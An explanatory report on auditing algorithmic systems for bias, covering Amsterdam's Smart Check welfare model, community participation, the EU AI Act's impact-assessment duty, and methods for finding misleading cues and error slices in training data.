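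City employees presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. This committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others advises the city on behalf of the people Smart Check would score. After the council commented, the city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. The council still objected after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

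That objection has some force. If the city flags 70 of every 1,000 applicants and 30 of the 1,000 have committed fraud, at least 40 of the 70 have not, however good the model is. But Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind, which are probably more common than fraud. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion in that group".

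The city went ahead and tested the model for bias, for which it had to choose a measure. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
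| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. All four figures are correct. The share of flags that are wrong equals the share of the group wrongly flagged divided by the share flagged, which for Dutch applicants is 13.7/34.6 = 39.6%. If the city had cut wrongful flags among non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% of the group while still flagging 53.0% of them, the share of their flags that were wrong would have fallen to 25.8%, and the gap between the groups on that measure would have grown from 6 points to 14. When the city flags the two groups at different rates, it cannot equalise both the share of each group wrongly flagged and the share of flags that are wrong.

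Amsterdam wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Someone who cared more about a flag meaning the same thing for everybody could have chosen differently.

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

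The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the remaining cases. This almost removed the gap between the two nationality groups on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not been looking for.

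In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that needed attention. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the model was biased against Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias.

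Chance may have contributed to the difference in a pilot of this size. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate would mean it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. The z formula for comparing selection rates then gives 1.4, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men and the rate for women was again 22% higher, z would be 2.1, above the threshold.

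The published accounts differ on some details. Guo and Geiger write that the city set March 2023 as the starting date and that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to between June and August and says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with nothing to compare it to. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date, which fits Lighthouse's dates better. Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned totals. The city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

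Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said that the possibility of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" her group had opposed the pilot. The council had been right about the risk, although it had not predicted which groups would suffer. Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always maintained this.

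### From a worry to a test

Amsterdam's analysts could measure gaps between groups, but they never tested for much of what people who distrusted the model feared. For example, a city spokesperson confirmed that the bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports did look, and found that the pilot model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. Van der Vliet had helped found an organisation for women on welfare in the 1970s, so parenthood could easily have come up if someone had asked the council which groups to test.

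The people to invite are those whom the errors would affect and those who see many such cases. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) argues for including ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the authorities, and civil society organisations. Benefit recipients can recognise an injustice without technical or legal training, but they often need such expertise to prove it. A Dutch municipal ombudsman also reports to the elected city council and can require the municipality to cooperate with an investigation. Intermediaries may still misjudge what recipients would say, so it is safer to invite recipients as well.

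Affected people can have the most influence before anyone has decided to build the system or chosen its training data and inputs. Smart Check was about two years old when the Participation Council first saw it. The city's elected council members heard about the pilot in the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt they were "being informed" and had no say.

Participants need the list of inputs, an account of what happens to someone the model flags, and the present system's error rates by group, but not the model's code. Without those error rates, they can't tell whether the model would be an improvement. Dutch cities publish registers of their algorithms, but de Troya and colleagues note that auditors and researchers have found the entries either too thin to be useful or too technical for citizens. A made-up applicant works better than a register entry. The journalists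 built one from the files that Amsterdam disclosed, and a city could let a panel change one input at a time and see how the score changes.

Suppose a member of such a panel works at a women's shelter and fears that the model will flag her clients as suspicious because they have moved so often. The city has no record of who has fled a violent partner, so it can't compare error rates for that group. But the number of addresses on file is one of Smart Check's inputs, so the auditor can restate her fear as the claim that the model flags people because they have had several addresses.

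The auditor takes 500 past applications that list one address and in which investigators found nothing wrong. The auditor then copies each application, changing only the number of addresses from one to four, to make 500 counterfactual pairs. Before anyone sees a result, the panel and the city agree that more than 10 additional flags would be unacceptable. If the model flags 40 of the originals and 75 of the copies, it relies on the number of addresses, and the 35 additional flags exceed the limit.

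The pairs could mislead if people who move often also differ in other inputs, such as earlier benefit claims. The shelter can describe a typical client's file, and the auditor can repeat the test with more realistic copies. The city may then reply that files with several addresses do contain errors more often, since entitlement can depend on who lives where. The disagreement is then about whether finding those errors justifies 35 needless investigations, or whether a phone call would do instead. If the city removes the input, the auditor has to test the new model too, because it may have learned to use a substitute.

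Some worries aren't about a specific cue. Henk Kroon, who assists benefit recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". Counterfactual pairs can't test that fear, but auditors should still record it, in Kroon's words, for whoever decides whether to use the system.

Affected people also disagree with one another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated the same chatbot responses. Men found them less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in them than liberal and White participants did. The paper warns that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. The shelter's clients might be 1% of applicants and would lose every vote. An auditor can avoid this by reporting each group's judgement separately, but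 someone must still decide. Naming that person or body at the start helps, as does requiring written reasons for overruling a group. In Amsterdam the decision to stop fell to Groot Wassink, who later told the city council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify.

### Whether participation finds what experts miss

De Troya and colleagues tested this on a small scale with Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare. Eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations drew maps of the system and of who controls what. Their contributions revealed hazards that the researchers could not have seen from the public register alone, including wrongful denials of benefits and decisions that citizens had no way to contest. The study doesn't show that a team of experts with full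 access would have missed these hazards. Avola applies written legal rules and learns nothing from data, so the hazards lay in how people used and supervised it, not in unintended correlations.

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study in which educators in Hawai‘i helped design auditing tools, cites more direct evidence from Qadri and colleagues, whose work found that evaluation by communities revealed culturally specific harms that standard evaluations miss. Amsterdam's record is mixed. The Participation Council foresaw discrimination, but the warning that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off came from Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, and journalists found the gap for parents.

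Recruiting people takes time, so researchers have begun to use language models to suggest harms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes several tools that prompt developers to reflect on what could go wrong, alongside older checklists and impact-assessment templates. Such a tool can produce a long list in minutes, and each item could become a pre-specified test. No study seems to have directly compared the harms listed by a language model and by a group of affected people for the same system, then checked which ones occur. Until one does, it is better to use a language model's suggestions to add to a panel's list than to replace the panel.

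A language model can also collect people's existing descriptions of harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) does this with Reddit comments. Reddit users tend to be younger, male, American and highly educated, so the paper acknowledges that its catalogue probably underrepresents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. Many welfare applicants belong to one of these groups. Users can also search for harmful behaviour themselves, using a separate method.

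### Consultation without power

A city can hold every meeting described here and still change nothing. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that the way institutions keep records makes this likely. Officials have to document participation, so they count attendance and sort comments into categories. The categories cover requests to change a feature but not demands against deploying the system, so the record omits those demands, and the institution can still truthfully say that it consulted the community.

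Pandey and Saxena base this on 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, which scores families for the risk of child maltreatment, the important choices came during procurement and design, before any community engagement. Detroit held a fully documented process on police surveillance that led to no change. Oakland did somewhat better, with an ordinance that gives residents a say in which surveillance technology the city buys. However, the ordinance's own organisers saw its exception for "exigent circumstances" as a way around it. Pandey and Saxena chose the cases for their differences, so the cases show how consultation can fail but not how often. But they also cite a survey of more than 80 papers, which found that most projects consulted people without giving them any power to decide.

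Amsterdam partly fits the pattern. The city accepted the Participation Council's advice to drop age, but continued the project after the council asked it to stop. It also kept testing, published what it was doing and ended the project when the results were bad, which is hard to explain if the consultation was only for show.

One reply to the objection is to give participation legal force. Pandey and Saxena agree that this is necessary but doubt that it is enough, because officials must also document compliance with a legal duty, which can lead to the same filtering. They point to early participatory design in Scandinavia, where trade unions backed workers' agreements about new technology and had power that didn't depend on the employer. An ombudsman who answers to the elected council has some of that independence.

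Another reply is that giving affected people a veto also has drawbacks. If the Participation Council had been able to stop Smart Check in 2022, the city might never have compared the model with its caseworkers or published its findings about the caseworkers' bias. But the city could have measured that bias without building a model, and the council had been complaining about discrimination for years.

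Better safeguards may not persuade people who reject such a system altogether. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their fundamental rejection of it. The study calls for vulnerable groups to take part in development. Unless that process can end in a decision not to build the system, it is only a search for a version those groups will tolerate.

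### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act will require many organisations to write down whom their systems could harm. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers. Before first using most kinds of high-risk AI system, they must identify the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. They must also describe how and how often they will use the system, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

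The article doesn't require them to speak to the people they list. An explanatory passage, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*, says only that, where appropriate, they "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The article also doesn't require evidence of which cues a model relies on. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide, but none of them identified the parenthood gap.

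The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed it shortly before that date. For the uses that Article 27 covers, such as employment, education and access to essential services, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendments, available on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, also let organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessment and require the EU's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire. These changes will save work, but Pandey and Saxena worry about this kind of record, which would have a space for affected groups but perhaps nowhere to record their refusal.

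Another amendment, which already applies, could help a panel that suspects bias by ethnicity or disability. It lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, if they need it to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. The amendment allows organisations that only use a system to test for bias in this way, but does not require them to.

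## Searching the training data for misleading cues

An auditor who has the training data can look for cues that neither a regulator nor the affected people have named. The search is like counting hospital tags in the invented X-ray example, except that the auditor doesn't know beforehand what to count. Candidate cues can come from the records kept with the data, from rules that a language model writes, or from concepts that a neural network has learned to recognise in text.

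### Ranking the attributes on record

Medical datasets often include notes on how staff collected each case, such as the year, the clinic or the type of machine. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built G-AUDIT, a tool that ranks these attributes by the risk that a model will exploit them. It gives each attribute two scores, called utility and detectability (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*).

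Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here Y is the label, A is the attribute and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. In the X-ray example half the patients are ill, so H(Y) is 1. Knowing the tag changes the odds to 95 to 5 and lowers the entropy to 0.29, so the tag's utility is 0.71. The tool also adjusts the score for the number of values an attribute can take.

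A useful attribute is harmless if the model can't detect it. To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate network to predict the attribute from the input, then test it on cases it was not trained on. This test could be misleading if one clinic treats most of the cancers, because a network could then predict the clinic by detecting cancer. Where the disease affects the input, the researchers therefore train one network on the malignant cases and another on the benign ones.

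They applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with these results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of a photograph can indicate which camera or clinic produced it, but has nothing to do with cancer. The researchers had resized every photograph to the same square size before training, yet the networks could still detect the original height, so the images must contain other traces of their origin. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three attributes at the top of the table.

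Even a cue with low utility can harm a model's performance. An attribute with two values would have a utility of about 0.05 if it let someone guess a fifty-fifty label correctly 63% of the time. To measure how much harm such a cue could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the photographs, controlled how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis, and trained models on the marked photographs. They then tested the models on photographs where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark had the same utility as the year or the image height, the models' score fell by about 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. This is a worst case, since a cue would rarely point to the wrong diagnosis in every photograph from a real clinic.

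In a second dataset, models read short extracts from medical records and judged whether the doctor's wording stigmatised the patient. Clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of the three tasks. A model that relies on specialty could still make more errors for women or Black patients, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

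The third dataset held 34,386 intensive care records, and many of its most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether staff take a measurement can depend on the hospital's practices as well as the patient's condition. The skin analysis could not have found such cues because the researchers excluded images with any missing attribute.

The tool can't distinguish a misleading attribute from a medically relevant one. Age may help to predict skin cancer for biological reasons, and Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgement to experts in the field. The tool also scores one attribute at a time. In the earlier example, where a tool accepted only black men and white women, race and sex would each have a utility of zero, although together they determine every decision.

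A bigger limitation is that the tool can rank only attributes that somebody has recorded. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026), which reports the study's publication in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes skin photographs from two clinics. One clinic treated mostly high-risk patients and often put a ruler beside the lesion, so a model could learn to associate rulers with cancer. The table of attributes includes neither rulers nor the marks that doctors draw on skin, which led one model to produce 40% more false positives, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. To include rulers or ink, someone would have to notice them and label them in thousands of photographs.

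### Rules written by a language model

A program can check text for many cues without hand labelling, but someone has to think of the cues first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose them. The main experiment uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers exploit negation words and words shared between the sentences in such data, so the method had known cues to rediscover.

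The language model GPT-4o received 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposed up to five patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that is either true or false for any pair. One rule is true if the second sentence contains a word such as "no", "never" or "didn't". Another is true if the second sentence has more than one and a half times as many words as the first. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched the description of the pattern. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.

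A program then ran every rule on every pair and compared the results with the labels. The measure is the odds ratio. Negation words appear in the second sentence of 31.6% of the contradictory pairs and about 13.9% of the others, which gives

(0.316 / 0.684) / (0.139 / 0.861) = 2.86

An odds ratio of 1 means the rule and the label are unrelated. Testing 172 rules against three labels requires 516 tests, so Ravuru and Srivastava applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and repeated the test on the held-out 30% of the data. Of the rules that passed both times, they kept the ten with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.

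So far the search has involved only the data. The next step is to quickly screen the trained classifier on pairs that contain the cue but have a different label, such as a pair with "not" in the second sentence that is not a contradiction. If the classifier predicts a contradiction more often for these than for pairs without the cue, it may rely on the cue, or it may be responding to something else these pairs have in common.

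To settle this, the researchers had GPT-4o edit the texts as little as possible to remove the cue while keeping the correct answer the same, which produced counterfactual pairs. They used the rule to confirm that the cue was gone and Qwen3-32B to check the answer. They counted a cue as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change was significant at the 1% level. A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct answer.

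### One dataset, two models, different cues

The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, because earlier work had already established which cues each one uses. All ten rules passed the quick screen for both models. The edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so relying on the screen alone would have overstated the evidence. The table lists six of the ten cues and the average effect, in percentage points, of removing each one.

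| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Effect on BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence much longer | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
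| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

Both models had trained on the same sentence pairs, so the same correlations were available to both. When the researchers retrained both models with other random seeds, the three cues were still confirmed only for BERT. A search of the data could not have predicted this difference. An auditor who replaces one model with another therefore has to repeat the edits, even if the training data haven't changed.

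The odds ratio was also a poor predictor of how much a model used a cue. Shared words had one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect on BERT. One likely reason is that this cue was common in BERT's training data. It applies to 88.5% of the pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, whereas the cue with the highest odds ratio applies to only 1% of contradictions.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the cue with the highest odds ratio, but the evidence for this is weak. They tested only 27 counterfactual pairs, which by their own calculation gave them a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, 7.4 points. The confirmed effect of negation words is close to that size. The odds ratio is also uncertain, because a rule that covers 1% of the contradictions in the held-back data and is right 83% of the time matches only about six pairs. It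 would be safer to call the question unresolved. The evidence that RoBERTa seems unaffected by "all" and "none" is also limited to 47 pairs, although the measured effect for "is" followed by "no" was almost exactly zero.

Other evidence suggests that the confirmed cues do cause errors. After the researchers adjusted BERT's training to discount these cues, its accuracy rose from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shared words often suggest the wrong answer.

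Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on film reviews, where they expected to find no misleading cues, to check that it would not confirm every candidate. The search turned up words such as "stupid" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. Of the cues that appeared often enough to test, the edits confirmed none of five in one dataset and none of eight in the other. The researchers explain that such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to recognise. The result is limited, however, because the edits had to preserve the review's opinion, so other words still conveyed it and BERT may have used those instead.

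The result was the opposite on CivilComments, a dataset of comments that classifiers sort into toxic and harmless. All ten selected cues moved the predictions of both models, by between 24 and 67 points. Six of the rules contain words for races, religions or sexual orientations. Together, these six cover all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight identity groups that the dataset's makers had labelled by hand, though the search had no access to those labels. The ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults and covered none of the eight groups.

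Words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. The method classes them as misleading cues, just as it does the word "Muslim", although an insult is a fairly good reason to call a comment toxic. When cues occurred together, the edits removed several at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on what one cue contributes.

### Labelling texts with a sparse autoencoder

An academic tone or a topic is hard to recognise with a line of code that can easily count words. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) search for correlations between such concepts using a language model's internal activity as it processes each text.

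A language model converts every token, which is a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. A single number in that list seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the list as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x is the original list, a is the list of features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ sets values to zero unless they are large enough. Training adjusts W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ to bring x̂ close to x, with a penalty for using many features at once. As a result, individual features tend to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs.

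Nobody chooses these concepts beforehand, so they need labels afterwards. A language model compares ten phrases that activate a feature with ten that don't, and writes a short description of the difference. Jiang and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder for the model Llama 3.3 70B, with descriptions for 61,521 features. They recorded a concept as present in a document if its feature was active on any token. Llama is used here only to detect concepts in the documents, so the model being audited can be a different one. Searching the audited model's own features is a separate method.

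With that many features there are about 1.9 billion pairs that might correlate. The researchers score each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

P(i) and P(j) are the shares of documents that contain each feature, and P(i, j) is the share that contains both. The result is 0 if the features occur together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose that out of 1,000 documents, 12 are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis and 10 are in Croatian and contain emojis. The number expected by chance to have both features is 0.24, and the NPMI is 0.81.

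Most pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting because their descriptions have related meanings, such as "dog" and "pet". The researchers therefore measure how similar the two descriptions are in meaning and keep only high-scoring pairs with dissimilar descriptions. This filter would keep "Croatian" and "emojis", for example.

The researchers tested whether the method could find correlations they had planted in a dataset. They mixed 10 artificial texts into 990 from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The planted texts were in Croatian with many emojis, explained baseball in slang, or argued for conservative economic policies in an academic tone. The sparse autoencoder recovered the planted correlations. A language model asked to read the 1,000 texts and list correlations found the planted ones only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

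In a larger test with 10,000 texts, the sparse autoencoder again recovered them. The researchers gave the language model the same texts in ten batches, and counted the batches in which it named the planted correlation:

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
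| Economics and academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the sparse autoencoder. The language model could name at most ten correlations per batch, while the sparse autoencoder method returned every pair above its thresholds, which someone then had to read through. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, and current models may well do better. They also chose correlations between concepts that the sparse autoencoder turned out to have features for, and it might have none for a real cue.

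On real data, the method found that offensive language in CivilComments correlates with mentions of race, gender and religion, much as GPT-4o's rules had. It also found a more surprising correlation in the data used to train Tulu-3, an openly published language model. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems included the words "I hope it is correct". The language model used for comparison listed 100 correlations in the same data, but not this one.

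Jiang and colleagues then checked whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit. They wrote new prompts that varied in subject, format and other features, and counted how often the phrase appeared. It appeared in answers to mathematics problems that had several parts and a named character, and in some answers to programming questions of that form. A model that Meta built from the same base never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training examples, but it's unclear whether anyone intended Tulu-3 to pick it up. The phrase is harmless, but a habit of expressing confidence or refusing requests could spread from one kind of prompt to another in the same way.

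### Cost, false alarms and blind spots

None of these searches is expensive by the standards of an audit. A full run of UNMASK on the sentence pairs cost $9.54 in language model fees, including $6.89 for writing the edits, which were used for both classifiers. G-AUDIT needs no training to calculate utility, but it has to train several networks per attribute to measure detectability. The networks' predictions can be reused if the same data are relabeled. A sparse autoencoder requires running a large model over every text once. Jiang and colleagues found it two to eight times cheaper than language models for describing how datasets differ, but they don't give a comparable figure for finding correlations, where much of the work is people reading pairs.

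UNMASK has the strictest protection against false alarms, since each rule must pass a corrected significance test twice. G-AUDIT ranks every attribute, so one will rank first even in a harmless dataset. The sparse autoencoder search selects pairs of features by how strong and how surprising their correlation is. Among 1.9 billion pairs, some rare features will coincide by accident, and a wrong description can make an obvious pair look surprising. When a language model rechecked the selected pairs, most were more strongly correlated than randomly chosen pairs, but not all held up.

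The cues each search misses depend on where its candidates come from. G-AUDIT would find a hospital tag if the dataset had a column for tags, and it is the only one of the three methods that its developers have tried on images. UNMASK can find only cues that a language model proposes and code can express. A sparse autoencoder is better suited to finding a cue such as the tone of a loan application, but its features also have gaps. A feature for a general concept sometimes fails to respond to some examples of that concept because a more specific feature responds to them instead. Goodfire, which made the sparse autoencoder in these experiments, had also removed many features related to harmful content, which are among those an auditor would most want.

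### What a data search cannot reveal about the model

RoBERTa did not rely on every cue that correlated with the labels. A model can also retain information about a cue that is of little use for its task, as with the photoacoustic scanners. Drenkow and colleagues trained a model to diagnose the skin lesions and could infer the year of collection from its internal values almost perfectly. They could also infer the patient's sex much better than chance, although sex was nearly useless for predicting cancer in that dataset.

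A model may also rely on a cue that doesn't correlate with the label in the data the auditor searches. BERT and RoBERTa had learned from large amounts of other text before training on the sentence pairs. If either had learned a cue there that didn't correlate with the labels in MNLI, the statistical tests would have rejected any rule for it, and nobody would have made the edits that could expose it. Most companies now build on a model someone else trained, and they can search at most the data they added.

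Outside auditors often can't search a system's training data, but they can apply the same methods to its inputs and outputs. Jiang and colleagues gave the same prompts to the chatbot Grok-4 and nine other leading models, and found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the question about 20 percentage points more often than any of the others. An auditor of a lender could similarly compare accepted with rejected applications. If the rejected ones more often had an informal tone, the auditor could rewrite some of them formally, keep the financial details the same, and submit both versions.

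## Searching for groups of cases on which the model fails

A model that relies on a misleading cue tends to make errors where the cue suggests the wrong answer, as with the hospital tag in the invented X-ray example. An auditor who doesn't already suspect the cue can therefore collect the errors and look for what they have in common. An error slice is a subgroup on which a model does badly, and slice discovery is the search for such subgroups. The auditor needs test cases with correct answers, but the subgroups don't have to be labelled.

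### The usual steps

A neural network first turns each case into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar vectors. For photographs this network is often CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures and can also match a phrase to the pictures it describes. An algorithm then sorts the vectors into clusters, and the auditor compares their error rates. A person or a language model describes what the cases in the clusters with the highest error rates share, such as "diseased lungs, no tag". Finally, the auditor measures the error rate again on new cases that fit the cluster.

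A model doesn't always fail on similar images for the same reason. Domino, a method from 2022, therefore clusters images using the model's predictions and the correct labels as well as the CLIP vectors. Its clusters tend to contain similar images that the model gets wrong in the same way.

### Why the worst cluster looks worse than it is

Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 cases right, and a search turns up this cluster:

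| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cluster | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All other cases | 950 | 900 | 94.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The cluster contains 50 cases, which is 5% of the total, but 30 of the 80 errors. It is hard to notice from the overall accuracy because getting all 50 cases right would raise accuracy by only three points.

However, the auditor chose this cluster because it had the most errors, and some of those may be due to chance. If a model is 92% accurate on every kind of case, any difference in accuracy between clusters is due to chance. With 20 clusters of 50 cases each, the expected number of errors per cluster is four, but the worst cluster will contain about eight on average, which looks like an accuracy of 84%. With 200 clusters of the same size, the worst will contain about ten errors, which looks like an accuracy of 80%.

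Thirty errors in a cluster of 50 cases are far more than chance would produce, so the model really is weak on that cluster, but its true accuracy there may be higher than the measured figure. Suppose there are 200 such clusters, overall accuracy is 92%, and the model's true accuracy is 50% on ten of them. Each of these ten should contain about 25 errors, but the worst will contain about 30 on average. The auditor would then report an accuracy of about 40% for that cluster when the true figure is 50%.

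Testing the model on fresh cases corrects this, because the bad luck that put the cluster at the top of the list doesn't carry over. The auditor has to choose the rule for assigning new cases to the cluster before seeing their results. One such rule assigns each case to the nearest cluster centre. Fifty fresh cases would still leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### FACTS: make the model worse, then cluster

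Large models often memorise their training data, including examples that break a correlation, so they make too few errors on those examples to cluster. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by training a second model that relies more heavily on the correlation. The main test used NICO++, a set of photographs in six categories. In the hardest version, about 95% of the pictures with a given background, such as grass, belonged to one category, such as birds. A standard model's training accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points higher on images that followed the correlation than on those that broke it.

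The first stage adds a penalty on large weights to the usual training objective:

loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared weights)

A large λ restricts the model to simple rules, and "grass means bird" is simpler than a rule based on a bird's shape. The researchers try several values of λ and, for each, take the model when its training accuracy peaks. They keep the λ for which the probability given to an image's correct label varies most within a class. Wide variation suggests that the model gives the correct label a high probability for birds on grass and a very low one for birds elsewhere. In the chosen model, the gap in training accuracy grew from 0.1 to 23 points.

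The second stage sorts the held-out images of each class into 36 groups. It uses the restricted model's scores for each label, which separate images that follow the correlation from those that break it, and CLIP vectors, which keep similar scenes together. A person then sees the ten most typical images of each group, starting with the least accurate group. For birds, the first three groups showed water, sunsets and trees, with accuracies of 21%, 22% and 33%. The model got every image right in a group of birds on grass.

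To score a method, researchers match each known group with the discovered group that fits it best, then count how many of the discovered group's ten most typical images belong to the known group. The average share is called precision at 10. On the hardest version of NICO++, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27, but the two tied on two easier datasets. The restricted model accounts for most of the improvement over Domino, since using its scores alone gave 0.58, while using CLIP vectors alone gave 0.38. Precision at 10 favors the methods, because researchers use the known groups to pick the best match from 216 discovered groups, which an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't do.

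Auditors' test data usually contain the same correlation as the training data, and FACTS performs worse on such data. *What could go wrong?* (2024) tested FACTS after it had learned its groups from biased images. In the hardest setting, its precision was 59% on balanced test images and 34% on biased ones. A simpler method of splitting and clustering scored 42% on the balanced images and 47% on the biased ones. The groups also depend on what was easy for the restricted model to learn, so the auditor still has to check whether the model in use fails on them.

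### Several weak subgroups in one class

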